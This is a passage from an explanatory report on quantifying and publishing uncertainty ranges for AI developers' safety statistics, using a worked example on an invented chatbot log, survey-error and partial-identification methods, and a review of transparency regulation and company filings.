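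An interval can also be too narrow because the simulation leaves out a source of error. In their results by platform, redrawing the keywords widened TikTok's interval from 17.9–22.6% to 12.6–25.5% but barely changed Facebook's. Facebook's posts also depended on the search method, since only LinkedIn had supplied random samples. But the researchers had no keyword lists for Facebook, so the simulation couldn't vary them.

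The label audit of the invented log has a similar gap. Its 3,000 unflagged conversations contained no cases, so every redraw of them will contain none. A plain bootstrap would therefore give a range of about 0.08% to 0.10%, which leaves out missed cases. The developer can fix this by drawing each round's miss rate from the values that are plausible after 3,000 conversations without a case. With a uniform prior, the range becomes about 0.09% to 0.21%, close to the range from adding the limits.

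Simulation captures variation from random steps the developer can repeat. It can't reveal errors that stay the same in every round, such as a wrong definition, traffic that was never logged, or a kind of case that both the classifier and the human readers miss.

### Total survey error

Pollsters have dealt with this problem for decades. They use the term total survey error for the combined effect of everything that separates a survey result from the truth. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues (2018) list four components that published margins usually omit:

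- **Frame error:** the list from which the pollster draws people doesn't match the population. In a chatbot log, this includes plans that the developer left out.
- **Nonresponse:** some of the people drawn don't answer. Users who opt out of data sharing have a similar effect.
- **Measurement error:** the recorded answers are wrong, as a classifier's labels may be.
- **Specification error:** the question doesn't match what the researcher wants to know, as when a definition counts explicit plans but the claim concerns all suicidal intent.

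Gong adds privacy noise to the list, as an error whose size the publisher controls.

Researchers can check a poll's total error against the election result. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post on the Shirani-Mehr study, explains that the study compared 4,221 late polls with the results of 608 American state-level elections and found a total error about twice what most reported margins implied. A reader pointed out that bias doesn't scale with sample size, and a coauthor of the study agreed that doubling the margin shouldn't be a general rule. For the invented log, doubling the sampling interval gives about 0.135% to 0.165%, which still excludes the true rate of 0.10%.

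Large samples make the rule worse. *Survey Statistics Total Margin of Error II* (2026) describes the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's result that the typical error of a non-random sample is about r√(N − n) times the usual standard error, where N − n is the number of records outside the sample and r is the correlation between being in the sample and being a case. With 100 million conversations outside the sample, a correlation of 0.001 makes the error ten times as large as the standard error.

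A developer can't check a safety statistic against the true rate the way a pollster can check a poll against the election result. It therefore has to estimate the total error by combining the separate errors, including those for which it has no data.

### Manski's bounds

The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, a way to combine errors into one range. It treats sampling error separately from problems that more of the same data would not solve. For those problems, the analyst works out every value that fits the data and a set of defensible assumptions, then reports the lowest and the highest.

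For missing traffic, let c be the share of conversations that the log covers, θ_in the rate among them and θ_out the rate among the rest. The overall rate is

c · θ_in + (1 − c) · θ_out

The log contains no information about θ_out. If the developer assumes it lies between L and U, the missing traffic adds (1 − c)(U − L) to the width of the range.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applied this to a presidential poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College. About 1.4% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach responded. Among the 1,532 respondents, Donald Trump had 54.4% of the two-party vote, with a conventional margin of error of ±2.5 points.

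| Assumption about the people who didn't respond | Estimate for Trump |
|---|---:|
| They vote like the respondents | 54.4% ± 2.5 |
| Trump's share is up to 10 points lower among them | 49.5% ± 5.1 |
| Trump's share among them is between 30% and 70% | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| None | 50.1% ± 49.3 |

The last three margins are the square root of the largest possible mean square error, which is variance plus squared bias. They describe a typical error in the worst case, without the multiplier of 1.96, so on the same scale the first margin would be only ±1.3. The table still shows how much the result depends on the assumption, since moderate doubt about the nonrespondents is enough to remove Trump's lead.

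Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less belief. Manski accuses economists and official forecasters of "incredible certitude", meaning exact figures that depend on unsupported assumptions, and attributes it to incentives, since both science and the public reward a clear answer. Mazzi, Mitchell and Carausu (2021), in *Measuring and Communicating the Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics*, likewise find that people often treat official figures as more certain than they are. They add that some errors are especially hard to measure in administrative records and big data sets, a description that fits chatbot logs well.

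Manski also criticises researchers who switch to an easier question to get a precise answer. The developer could do that by reporting a rate only for the conversations its log covers. That range, 0.08% to 0.20%, requires no assumption about the unlogged ones. It is sound as long as the headline says it covers only logged conversations, but misleading if readers take it as the rate for the whole product.

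### The final range for the invented log

Suppose the developer assumes that the rate in the excluded traffic is somewhere between zero and 0.60%, three times the top of the audit's range. The limits for all traffic are then

lowest: 0.7 × 0.08% + 0.3 × 0% ≈ 0.06%

highest: 0.7 × 0.20% + 0.3 × 0.60% = 0.32%

This range is about 16 times as wide as the sampling interval, and random variation from sampling a million conversations accounts for almost none of the width. About two-thirds of the width comes from the excluded traffic and a quarter from possible missed cases. The voting rule for human readers also has little effect here. Requiring both readers to accept each flagged case would lower the bottom of the range to about 0.05%, and requiring only one would leave the top at 0.32%.

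The assumed ceiling of 0.60% therefore deserves the most scrutiny. The next table shows what happens when it changes.

| Assumed rate in the excluded traffic | Range for all traffic |
|---|---:|
| Same as in the log | 0.08% to 0.20% |
| 0 to 0.30% | 0.06% to 0.23% |
| 0 to 0.60% | 0.06% to 0.32% |
| 0 to 1.20% | 0.06% to 0.50% |
| 0 to 100% | 0.06% to 30% |

The same arithmetic shows where more work would help. Each row below adds one measurement to the original audit, with a supposed result.

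| Extra measurement | Result | Range for all traffic |
|---|---|---:|
| Ten times as many conversations in the log | Same share flagged | 0.06% to 0.32% |
| Read the other 1,200 flagged conversations | 620 more true cases | 0.06% to 0.31% |
| Read 27,000 more unflagged conversations | 6 cases | 0.06% to 0.28% |
| Read 3,000 random excluded conversations | No cases | 0.06% to 0.17% |
| Read 3,000 random excluded conversations | 6 cases | 0.08% to 0.27% |

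Reading 3,000 excluded conversations narrows the range more than reading 27,000 from the log, even if the excluded ones contain several cases, and it replaces the assumption with data. But some users opted out so that nobody would read their chats. A developer might be able to sample minors' or business conversations but not the opted-out ones, and would then need an assumption only for the part it can't sample.

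### Whether such ranges are too wide to use

The usual objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be informative. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped to propose them for surveys in 1954, but had decided by 1977 that the values were too large to be useful. The objection is even stronger for rare events. If a log leaves out 1% of traffic and the developer assumes nothing about it, the upper limit on the rate exceeds 1%, which is ten times the true rate in the invented log. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, and a range of 0.06% to 30% would be too wide by that standard.

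But few people propose stopping there. Manski describes a large middle ground between assuming nothing and assuming enough to get a single number, and the range of 0.06% to 0.32% lies in it. Bounds can also be narrow. *Bounding MrP* (2026), on estimating local opinion from national surveys, found them tight and informative for Swiss referendums and for American views on same-sex marriage. It suggests that researchers who prefer a single estimate should still compute the bounds, because the bounds' width shows how much the estimate depends on its assumptions.

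Whether a range is too wide depends on the decision. A fivefold range is too wide for detecting a 20% improvement between two models, but narrow enough for deciding whether to staff a response team for an event that affects at least one conversation in 1,800. That lower limit needs no assumption about the excluded traffic, because the rate there can't be below zero. Cochran's objection is therefore a good reason to avoid assumption-free upper limits for rare events, but not a reason to use the sampling interval instead.

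### Why this is not a 95% interval

The range of 0.06% to 0.32% isn't guaranteed to contain the true rate 95% of the time, because its largest part comes from a judgement. If the excluded traffic really has a rate of 2%, the true overall rate is about 0.67%, and the range would miss it every time the study was repeated.

Bounds can be given a proper confidence interval, as *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) did for reviewers' ratings of their own expertise and confidence. It filled in each missing rating with the lowest possible value for one limit and the highest for the other, then widened both limits to allow for sampling error. The questionnaire's scale guaranteed that no rating could fall outside those values. In the invented log, only zero and 100% are guaranteed in that way, but 0.60% is the developer's opinion.

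The developer can claim only that, if the rate in the excluded traffic is no higher than 0.60%, this method gives a range that contains the true rate at least about 90% of the time, the same guarantee as for the label audit.

The developer could get a probability by treating every rate from zero to 0.60% as equally likely. A simulation would then give a 95% range of about 0.08% to 0.28%. This range is narrower only because of an assumption the developer has no evidence for. For the same reason, the midpoint of 0.19% isn't a best estimate of the true rate. If the excluded traffic resembles the log, the true rate is 0.10%, about half the midpoint.

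## What the published statement must contain

A developer that has calculated a range still has to explain it to people who will never see the data. The text that does this is an uncertainty statement, and it should contain ten items:

1. The target quantity, with its event, population, unit, period and product. If any of these is vague, readers will fill the gap themselves, as Dawn's headline did with OpenAI's figure.
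2. Coverage, including each excluded group and its share of the traffic. Readers can convert a share into bounds on the overall rate, which a bare list of exclusions doesn't allow.
3. The sample size, the number of cases found and the unit that the developer sampled. The number of cases determines most of the sampling error for rare events, and the unit shows whether one person could have contributed many records.
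4. The labelling method, its measured error rates and the number of human labels behind them. Fiedler has a reporting checklist that asks for sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, and for whether the developer measured them separately for each model.
5. Privacy operations and their parameters. Ted points out that ε alone is not enough to work out the error. Readers also need the shape and scale of the noise and every other change to the data, including how much a cap removed.
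6. Corrections. The developer should name the method and give the raw figure too, or readers may compare one company's raw figure with another's corrected one.
7. A range, and the errors it includes. An interval labelled only "95%" might cover nothing but sampling error.
8. Known errors that the range leaves out, with their likely direction. "We excluded business chats, so the rate is probably too high" is much more useful than "the data have limitations".
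9. Changes of method since the last figure. Readers will otherwise attribute any difference to the product.
10. Who checked the figure, what they could see and who paid them. Google, for example, hired an outside academic to assess how it measures rule-breaking on YouTube. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, called the method "thoroughly sensible" after reading company documents, interviewing staff and analysing summary data. That supports the method, but it doesn't show that Google applied it correctly in any particular quarter.

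Few people will read all ten, so the developer should publish a short sentence for everyone and a technical note for those who want to check it. British official statisticians already work this way. The Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018) recommends that the headline findings include any caveat that changes what a number means, and that a separate quality report give the detail. Where statisticians can't quantify an error, they should still judge its likely size and direction.

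The guidance warns against hiding important caveats in footnotes, where OpenAI put its explanation of false alarms. The guidance's example of a good headline gives an estimate that between 220 and 250 people died in drink-drive accidents in Great Britain in 2016, with a central estimate of 230. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Refreshing the Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) announced a newer edition of the code on which the guidance is based.

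### How readers respond to a range

A company may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust its figures. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments on this question, with 4,249 people in total. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw either a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

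The table shows the pooled effects from the four experiments, compared with presenting a figure on its own. Each effect is the difference between two groups' average ratings, divided by the standard deviation of individual ratings.

| Rating | Range added | Sentence added |
|---|---:|---:|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

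A range therefore reduces trust only slightly, and less than a vague warning does. The researchers also ran a field experiment with 1,531 readers of a BBC News article about unemployment. Giving a range of 3.7% to 4.1% alongside the figure of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no detectable effect on trust in it or in the statisticians.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in a larger replication, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries in spring 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale and had no significant effect on trust in its source. Adding a sentence that mentioned uncertainty without giving a range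 lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in its source by 0.12 points.

In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, a range around current or forecast deaths had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. The vague sentence again lowered trust in the number, but not in the source. No format raised trust in either study, so a company shouldn't expect reporting uncertainty to increase trust.

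Some of the detailed results affect how a developer should word its statement. The word "estimated" alone did not make a number seem less certain, so OpenAI's "around 0.15%" probably doesn't convey much doubt either. OpenAI's separate warning that its estimates may change materially is more explicit. Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a similar caveat, about likely revisions to British GDP figures, had no effect on trust in the source.

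Van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the width of a range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Readers may therefore overlook an unusually wide range unless the writer points it out.

Leaving out the central figure may reduce trust somewhat. In one experiment, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding a range of 17,000 to 215,000 did not significantly lower their trust in the number, but giving the range without the 116,000 lowered it by about a third of a standard deviation. A developer with no defensible central figure has to accept some loss of trust.

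None of these experiments tested a company reporting on harm linked to its own product, and readers may be more suspicious of such a company. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25% and 49% of participants across studies saw ranges for environmental health risks as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

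### Whether readers can use the error figures

Triedman and colleagues watched 15 people with data-science experience work with two versions of Wikipedia's page-view data, one rounded and one with differential privacy. The researchers wrote documentation that explained how each dataset was collected, processed and protected, and how the protection affected its accuracy. When asked for the uncertainty of a single figure, 14 of the 15 found the right interval in the documentation.

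Only three participants knew how averaging ten daily figures affects the interval. In the differentially private data, each figure has a margin of about ±36 views. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the margin for the average is smaller by a factor of √10, or about ±11. In the rounded data, the guaranteed range stays just as wide, because every figure is rounded up and all ten errors could be large. Several participants thought the errors would build up, and one compared them to interest on savings.

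The study was small and not designed to represent all data users. But if experienced analysts make this mistake, most readers of a safety report probably will too. Each noisy country count for the invented log has a margin of ±15. The correct margin for the sum of 100 countries is about ±139, but a reader might reuse ±15 or add up the margins to get ±1,500.

The developer should therefore publish ranges for the totals and comparisons that readers are likely to want. Triedman and colleagues also recommend software that carries the noise information through each step of an analysis.

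The documentation included worked examples of what participants could and could not conclude from the data, which they found especially helpful. British official statistics sometimes include similar guidance. A Department for Transport release quoted by the Government Statistical Service has a section headed "What we cannot conclude". It explains that a fall in road deaths was small enough to be natural variation, and that new reporting systems at about half of police forces had affected the figures for serious injuries.

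### The statement for the invented log

Suppose the event in the invented log is a user's explicit statement of a plan for self-harm. The public version could read:

> We estimate that between 6 and 32 in every 10,000 conversations (0.06% to 0.32%) with our chatbot from 2 to 8 March contained an explicit plan for self-harm. The range is wide mainly because we could not examine 30% of conversations. We assume that no more than 60 in every 10,000 of the unexamined conversations contained such a plan.

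The assumption belongs in the public version because the upper limit depends on it. The statement gives no central figure, because readers would mistake the midpoint for a best estimate. If the developer needs a single number for a headline, it can use "at least 6 in every 10,000", which doesn't depend on the assumption.

The technical note would contain the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
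| Target quantity | Share of all conversations with the chatbot from 2 to 8 March in which a user states an explicit plan for self-harm, as judged by one trained reader |
| Coverage | 70% of conversations. The log excludes minors, business customers and people who opted out of data sharing, among others |
| Sample | 1,000,000 conversations drawn at random, of which the classifier flagged 1,500. The unit is the conversation, not the user |
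| Labelling | A prompted language model, version 2. A reader confirmed 180 of 300 randomly chosen flagged conversations (60%) and found no cases in 3,000 unflagged ones. Sensitivity could be as low as 45% |
| Privacy | No noise or caps in the worldwide figures. Country counts include at most five conversations per user and Laplace noise of scale 5 (ε = 1 per user for this week) |
| Corrections | The raw flagged share was 0.15%. We removed the estimated false alarms, which left 0.09%, and allowed for missed cases |
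| Range | 0.08% to 0.20% for the conversations covered, allowing for sampling and labelling errors, with at least about 90% confidence. 0.06% to 0.32% for all conversations, if the rate in the excluded ones is between 0 and 0.60% |
| Errors left out | A second reader agreed on 85% of the flagged conversations. Counting only cases that both accepted would lower the bottom of the range to 0.05%. Cases that human readers also miss would make the true rate higher. Other weeks may differ in either direction |
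| Changes of method | None, as this is the first figure |
| Checks | A team that did not build the classifier repeated the calculation. Nobody outside the company has checked it |

The 45% comes from the audit's limits. If only 54% of the 1,500 flagged conversations are true cases and 0.1% of the unflagged conversations are missed cases, the classifier caught about 816 cases and missed about 998, so it caught 45% of all cases.

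Readers who disagree with the ceiling of 0.60% can use the note to substitute their own. The note should end with a few examples of what the figure can and can't support. The developer can use it to plan for at least 6 such conversations in every 10,000, but it can't show how many people were involved or whether this chatbot is safer than another company's.

### Rewriting OpenAI's sentence

OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent could take a similar form. The words in square brackets mark what only the company can fill in:

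> In an initial analysis, OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in the week of [dates] had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Allowing for [errors included], the true share is between [lowest] and [highest]. The estimate leaves out [groups], who make up [share] of users. Later figures may not be comparable.

The next table compares what OpenAI disclosed in its October 2025 post with what a technical note would still need.

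| Item | Disclosed | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | The event, the unit and a period of one week | Dates, and how many flagged messages it takes to count a user |
| Coverage | Active users of ChatGPT | Plans, ages, languages and other exclusions, with their shares |
| Sample | Nothing | Number of users and conversations examined, and how OpenAI chose them |
| Labelling | The system accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real cases | Precision, sensitivity and number of human labels |
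| Privacy | Nothing | Any noise, caps or editing |
| Corrections | Nothing | Whether 0.15% is a raw or a corrected share |
| Range | "Around" | Lowest and highest values, and the errors they include |
| Errors left out | Small differences in measurement can have a large effect | Likely direction of each error |
| Changes of method | This is an initial analysis, and later measurements may not be comparable | A record of changes with each new figure |
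| Checks | Outside experts reviewed the definitions | Who checked the calculation, and what they could see |

The post's figures for agreement between clinicians concern ChatGPT's replies, so they don't supply the missing information on how accurately OpenAI identified users with signs of suicidal planning.

Of the missing numbers, precision and sensitivity would help most. If 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, the true share among the users covered equals 0.15% multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity. That would be about 0.09% with 50% precision and 80% sensitivity, and 0.27% with 90% precision and 50% sensitivity. If OpenAI has not measured these rates, it could publish a few such scenarios and label them as assumptions.

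According to a footnote, some users appear in more than one risk category, so readers can't add up the shares for psychosis or mania (0.07%), suicidal planning (0.15%) and emotional reliance (0.15%). The share of users with at least one of these signs could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the categories overlap as much as possible, to 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

### Platforms that already publish ranges

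Social media companies have published ranges for similarly rare events for years. Google's *Transparency Report* gives lower and upper bounds for YouTube's violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos that break the platform's rules, excluding spam. To estimate the rate, Google samples views and sends the videos to reviewers. The reported range was 0.63% to 0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 and 0.08% to 0.09% in the last quarter of 2024.

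But the page gives no sample size or confidence level, and doesn't specify which errors the bounds include. Assuming a simple random sample, the 2017 bounds imply a sample of roughly 130,000 views if they are a 95% interval, or about 90,000 if they are a 90% interval. Neither calculation allows for reviewers' mistakes. The 2024 bounds are also heavily rounded, so the unrounded range could be anything from almost zero to 0.02 percentage points wide.

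Meta publishes prevalence as a range too. It also reports the precision of its enforcement, which averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026 (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026).

These reports show that a company can publish ranges for shares below 0.1%. An AI developer has a harder task, because checking labels exposes private chats to human readers, while most YouTube videos are already public. It may have to use fewer human labels and publish a wider range.

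### Comparisons over time

A change of method can make it impossible to judge whether a problem is getting better or worse. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), for example, the reported prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The ranges don't overlap, so a reader who looked only at the numbers would conclude that the problem had grown. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples. It also plans to use AI tools to measure prevalence in later reports, which could cause another break in the series.

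The best remedy is to run the old and new methods on the same records. Suppose the developer of the invented log replaces its classifier in April. The old one flagged 0.15% of conversations in March and the new one flags 0.12% in April, an apparent fall of 20%. The developer then runs the new classifier on the March sample and it flags only 0.10%, which means that the rate measured by the new classifier rose by 20% between March and April.

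If the chatbot's underlying model changed, the developer also needs human labels from both months, because the classifier's error rates may differ between the two models, as they did in Fiedler's experiments.

If the developer has already deleted the old records, it should mark the break in its charts and avoid calculating a percentage change across it. An official British release on private rents, quoted in the Government Statistical Service's guidance, goes further by including no time series and advising users not to infer trends from one release to the next.

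A public record of changes helps readers interpret a long series. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025, but doesn't give the size of the effect. The long fall in that rate is probably real, since new rules tend to raise it. But Google calculates each quarter's rate with the method in use at the time, so changes in sampling or review could account for part of the fall.

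A change between two periods needs its own uncertainty range, even when the method stays the same. In the unemployment figures that van der Bles and colleagues used, a total of 1,484,000 had a margin of about ±5%, but a year-on-year fall of 116,000 had a margin of ±99,000, or ±85%. Errors that affect both periods equally can instead leave the level very uncertain but the percentage change well known. Readers can't tell which case applies by checking whether the two periods' published ranges overlap.

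### Other common faults

Some published figures have more digits than their accuracy supports. Google reported that YouTube removed 842,831,976 comments in the third quarter of 2023, then found bugs in its reporting system and revised the total to 893,635,095, which changed the second digit. To its credit, Google published the old and new totals side by side. A rate with a range of 0.06% to 0.32% doesn't need more than two decimal places, and the developer should round the ends of the range outward.

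Another mistake is to multiply a rate by the number of users without also converting the rate's range. If the true share behind OpenAI's 0.15% could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.40%, the widely reported 1.2 million people would become a range of 400,000 to 3.2 million. The user total must also cover the same people as the rate. If the rate comes from adults on consumer plans, applying it to all 800 million weekly users assumes that everyone else behaves the same way. A developer can prevent most of these mistakes by publishing its own estimate of the number of people, with a range.

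A statement that reports a percentage fall also needs to give the starting level. OpenAI gives the levels before and after for its test on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, in which the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91%. The same result could appear as a 14-point improvement, an 18% increase in acceptable replies or a 61% fall in unacceptable ones. For real traffic, OpenAI gives only the 65% fall, without the starting level.

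The statement must also name the comparison model. The 65% compares the updated GPT-5 with the August version, while the 52% fall that clinicians found in a separate test compares GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. Reports of unfavourable changes can also omit the underlying numbers. Meta disclosed that a bug briefly caused mistaken removals to more than double, but did not give the number.

Publishing only favourable figures can mislead even if each one is correct. Suppose a developer tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, none of which has really changed. With independent 95% intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant fall. If the developer publishes only that one, readers will see an improvement that never happened. The developer should announce in advance which figures it will publish and how often, then publish all of them each time.

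The choice of denominator can also make a company's error rate look lower. In March 2026 Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced. Its later precision figure of around 91% implies that about 9% of its enforcement actions were mistakes. Both could be true if, for example, Meta removed 1% of all content and 9% of those removals were wrong, because it would then have wrongly removed 0.09% of all content. Readers can use the first figure to judge the risk to an average post and the second to judge how far to trust a removal.

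### What can stay confidential

Some of the material a developer holds would help attackers or expose users if published. Companies may object to the ten items for this reason, but most of that material is not in them. The table shows what belongs in the public statement, what belongs in a confidential annex for people bound to secrecy, such as auditors, and what belongs in neither.

| Material | Where it belongs | Reason |
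|---|---|---|
| Definition, dates, coverage shares and sample size | Public | They don't identify anyone or show how to evade the classifier |
| Overall error rates and number of human labels | Public | They show how often the classifier fails, but not how to make it fail |
| Type and scale of noise, ε and caps | Public | Differential privacy still holds if attackers know them |
| Range, omitted errors, changes of method and checks | Public | Readers can't judge the figure without them |
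| Prompts and thresholds of a misuse classifier | Annex | People could use them to write messages that the classifier misses |
| Successful attack prompts | Annex | Others could repeat the attacks |
| Exact counts for small groups | Annex | They could reveal what one person did |
| Total traffic, if it is a trade secret | Annex | Shares are enough for the public range |
| Names and raw conversations | Neither | A checker can read a sample on the company's own systems |
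| Random noise values, and the seeds that generate them | Neither | Anyone who has them can remove the noise |

The objection about attackers is most serious for detailed error rates. Suppose a misuse classifier catches 95% of harmful requests in English but only 20% in Burmese. If the developer published both rates, attackers would know which language to use. The developer can put the breakdown in the annex and state publicly that the classifier misses more cases in some languages and that the published misuse rate is therefore probably too low.

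The same breakdown for a classifier that detects distress can usually be published, because few people in distress try to evade it. Anthropic published its classifier prompts for *Who's in Charge?*, where users also had little reason to avoid detection.

Privacy is mostly a problem for small groups. Reporting that 180 of 300 flagged conversations were true cases identifies nobody, but reporting a similar count for three conversations from one small country might identify someone. The developer should add noise to such counts or keep them in the annex.

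A sentence explaining why the developer added noise could be as useful to readers as the value of ε. Some readers may wrongly assume that a more informative release must be less private. Several participants in the study by Triedman and colleagues thought the rounded data were safer because they were less accurate, although rounding offers no formal guarantee. Others questioned why page views needed protection at all. Most understood once the researchers asked them to imagine a Malaysian speaker in Luxembourg, whose reading might stand out even in a table of totals.

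## What regulators and auditors should require and check

Five sets of rules in Europe and the United States are relevant to safety figures from confidential data. None requires a company to publish an uncertainty interval, and only one requires error rates.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Figure required | Error rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | In force, with standard templates since July 2025 | Counts of moderation actions, and a measure of exposure to rule-breaking content | Accuracy, precision and recall | No |
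| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, final since July 2025 | None specified | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None specified | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026, with reports from July 2027 | Yearly count of crisis referrals | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in 2027 | None specified | No | No |

### What the rules ask for

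The DSA governs how online services moderate content. The templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) require services to report the accuracy, precision and recall of each automated moderation system. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also break these down by official EU language. Companies have to describe how they calculated the figures, explain any change that affects them, and give a measure of exposure, such as the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. These requirements cover much of the list of contents for an uncertainty statement, but the instructions don't require lower and upper limits for each rate or the number of human labels used to calculate it.

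These rules now cover chatbots, at least partly. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to assess risks that include harm to users' mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The new duties, including independent audits and data access, apply to ChatGPT's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). They may therefore not cover a conversation about suicide that involves no search.

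Developers of the most capable models can sign the EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

California's SB 53 also covers the most powerful models. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). These reports describe single events, so they contain no rates. Large developers must also publish summaries and results of their catastrophic risk assessments. A system card can fulfil this duty, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, so the uncertainty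 intervals in some system cards are voluntary.

SB 53 lets developers redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. A developer could therefore withhold an error rate from the public but would have to keep a record of it for that time. New York's RAISE Act is similarly narrow. Mengesha and colleagues note that it applies to a handful of developers, covers only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and does not require public disclosure.

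The California Legislature's *SB243*, which covers companion chatbots, is the only one of the five that requires a specific number about suicide. From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred a user to a crisis service. An earlier version, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. It would also have required regular independent audits, which the final law does not.

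Referrals are easier to count than distress, but a referral count doesn't measure how many people were in distress. If the classifier in the invented log triggered a referral for every flag, the operator would report 1,500 referrals, of which 700 were unnecessary, while 200 people in need would get none. An operator that improved its classifier to catch those 200 would report a higher number and might look less safe. The law also doesn't require operators to report how many conversations took place, so nobody can calculate a referral rate from the reports.

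### What companies have filed

Companies published the first reports using the EU's standard templates in February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the reports from the eight largest social media platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Most platforms reported nearly perfect classifiers. YouTube entered ranges instead of averages in the section on automated moderation. Trujillo and colleagues list this among YouTube's formatting problems, so the template may discourage companies from showing uncertainty.

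Accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects rare events. The classifier in the invented log is 99.91% accurate, and one that never flagged anything would be 99.90%. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%.

The three rates are more informative together, because they imply how common violations were in the data that the company used for testing. Wrong labels are either missed cases or false alarms, so if θ is the share of violations in the test data,

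1 − accuracy = θ · [ (1 − recall) + recall · (1 − precision)/precision ]

Solving this for θ gives the last column of the table, assuming each platform calculated its three rates from one set of items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
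| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% |

No single dataset could produce all of Snapchat's rates, which may be averages over several systems. TikTok's rates imply a test set made up almost entirely of violations, which would provide very little information about false alarms on ordinary posts. YouTube's recall would mean that its systems miss 99.85% of violations, but the figure probably reflects an unusual definition, since YouTube reported 99.96% recall for advertisements. A regulator could resolve these questions by requiring the four counts behind the rates (true and false positives, true and false negatives) for each test set.

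Platforms must also send a record of every moderation decision to a public EU database, so outsiders can compare it with the platforms' reports. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service, Facebook's totals roughly agree, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. The totals differ widely for LinkedIn (0.15 million in the database and 4.01 million in its report) and for YouTube, excluding advertisements (0.17 million and 29.95 million). Denominators can also be odd. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

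AI companies have begun to use the same templates, which don't always suit a service like Claude, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* discloses that the typical response time for each broad category of complaint is the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many complaints each contains. This could mislead readers. If three subcategories have medians of 2, 100 and 200 hours, the category's figure is 100 hours, even if nearly every complaint was in the first.

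Counts published without error rates leave even more uncertainty. Anthropic reports on its transparency hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 0.4% of bans were wrong if every unappealed ban was correct, and about 11% were wrong if unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen bans would narrow this range considerably. The page also lists 15,079 reports of child abuse material or exploitation, but its three subtotals add up to 14,825, with no explanation for the other 254.

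### The order of an audit

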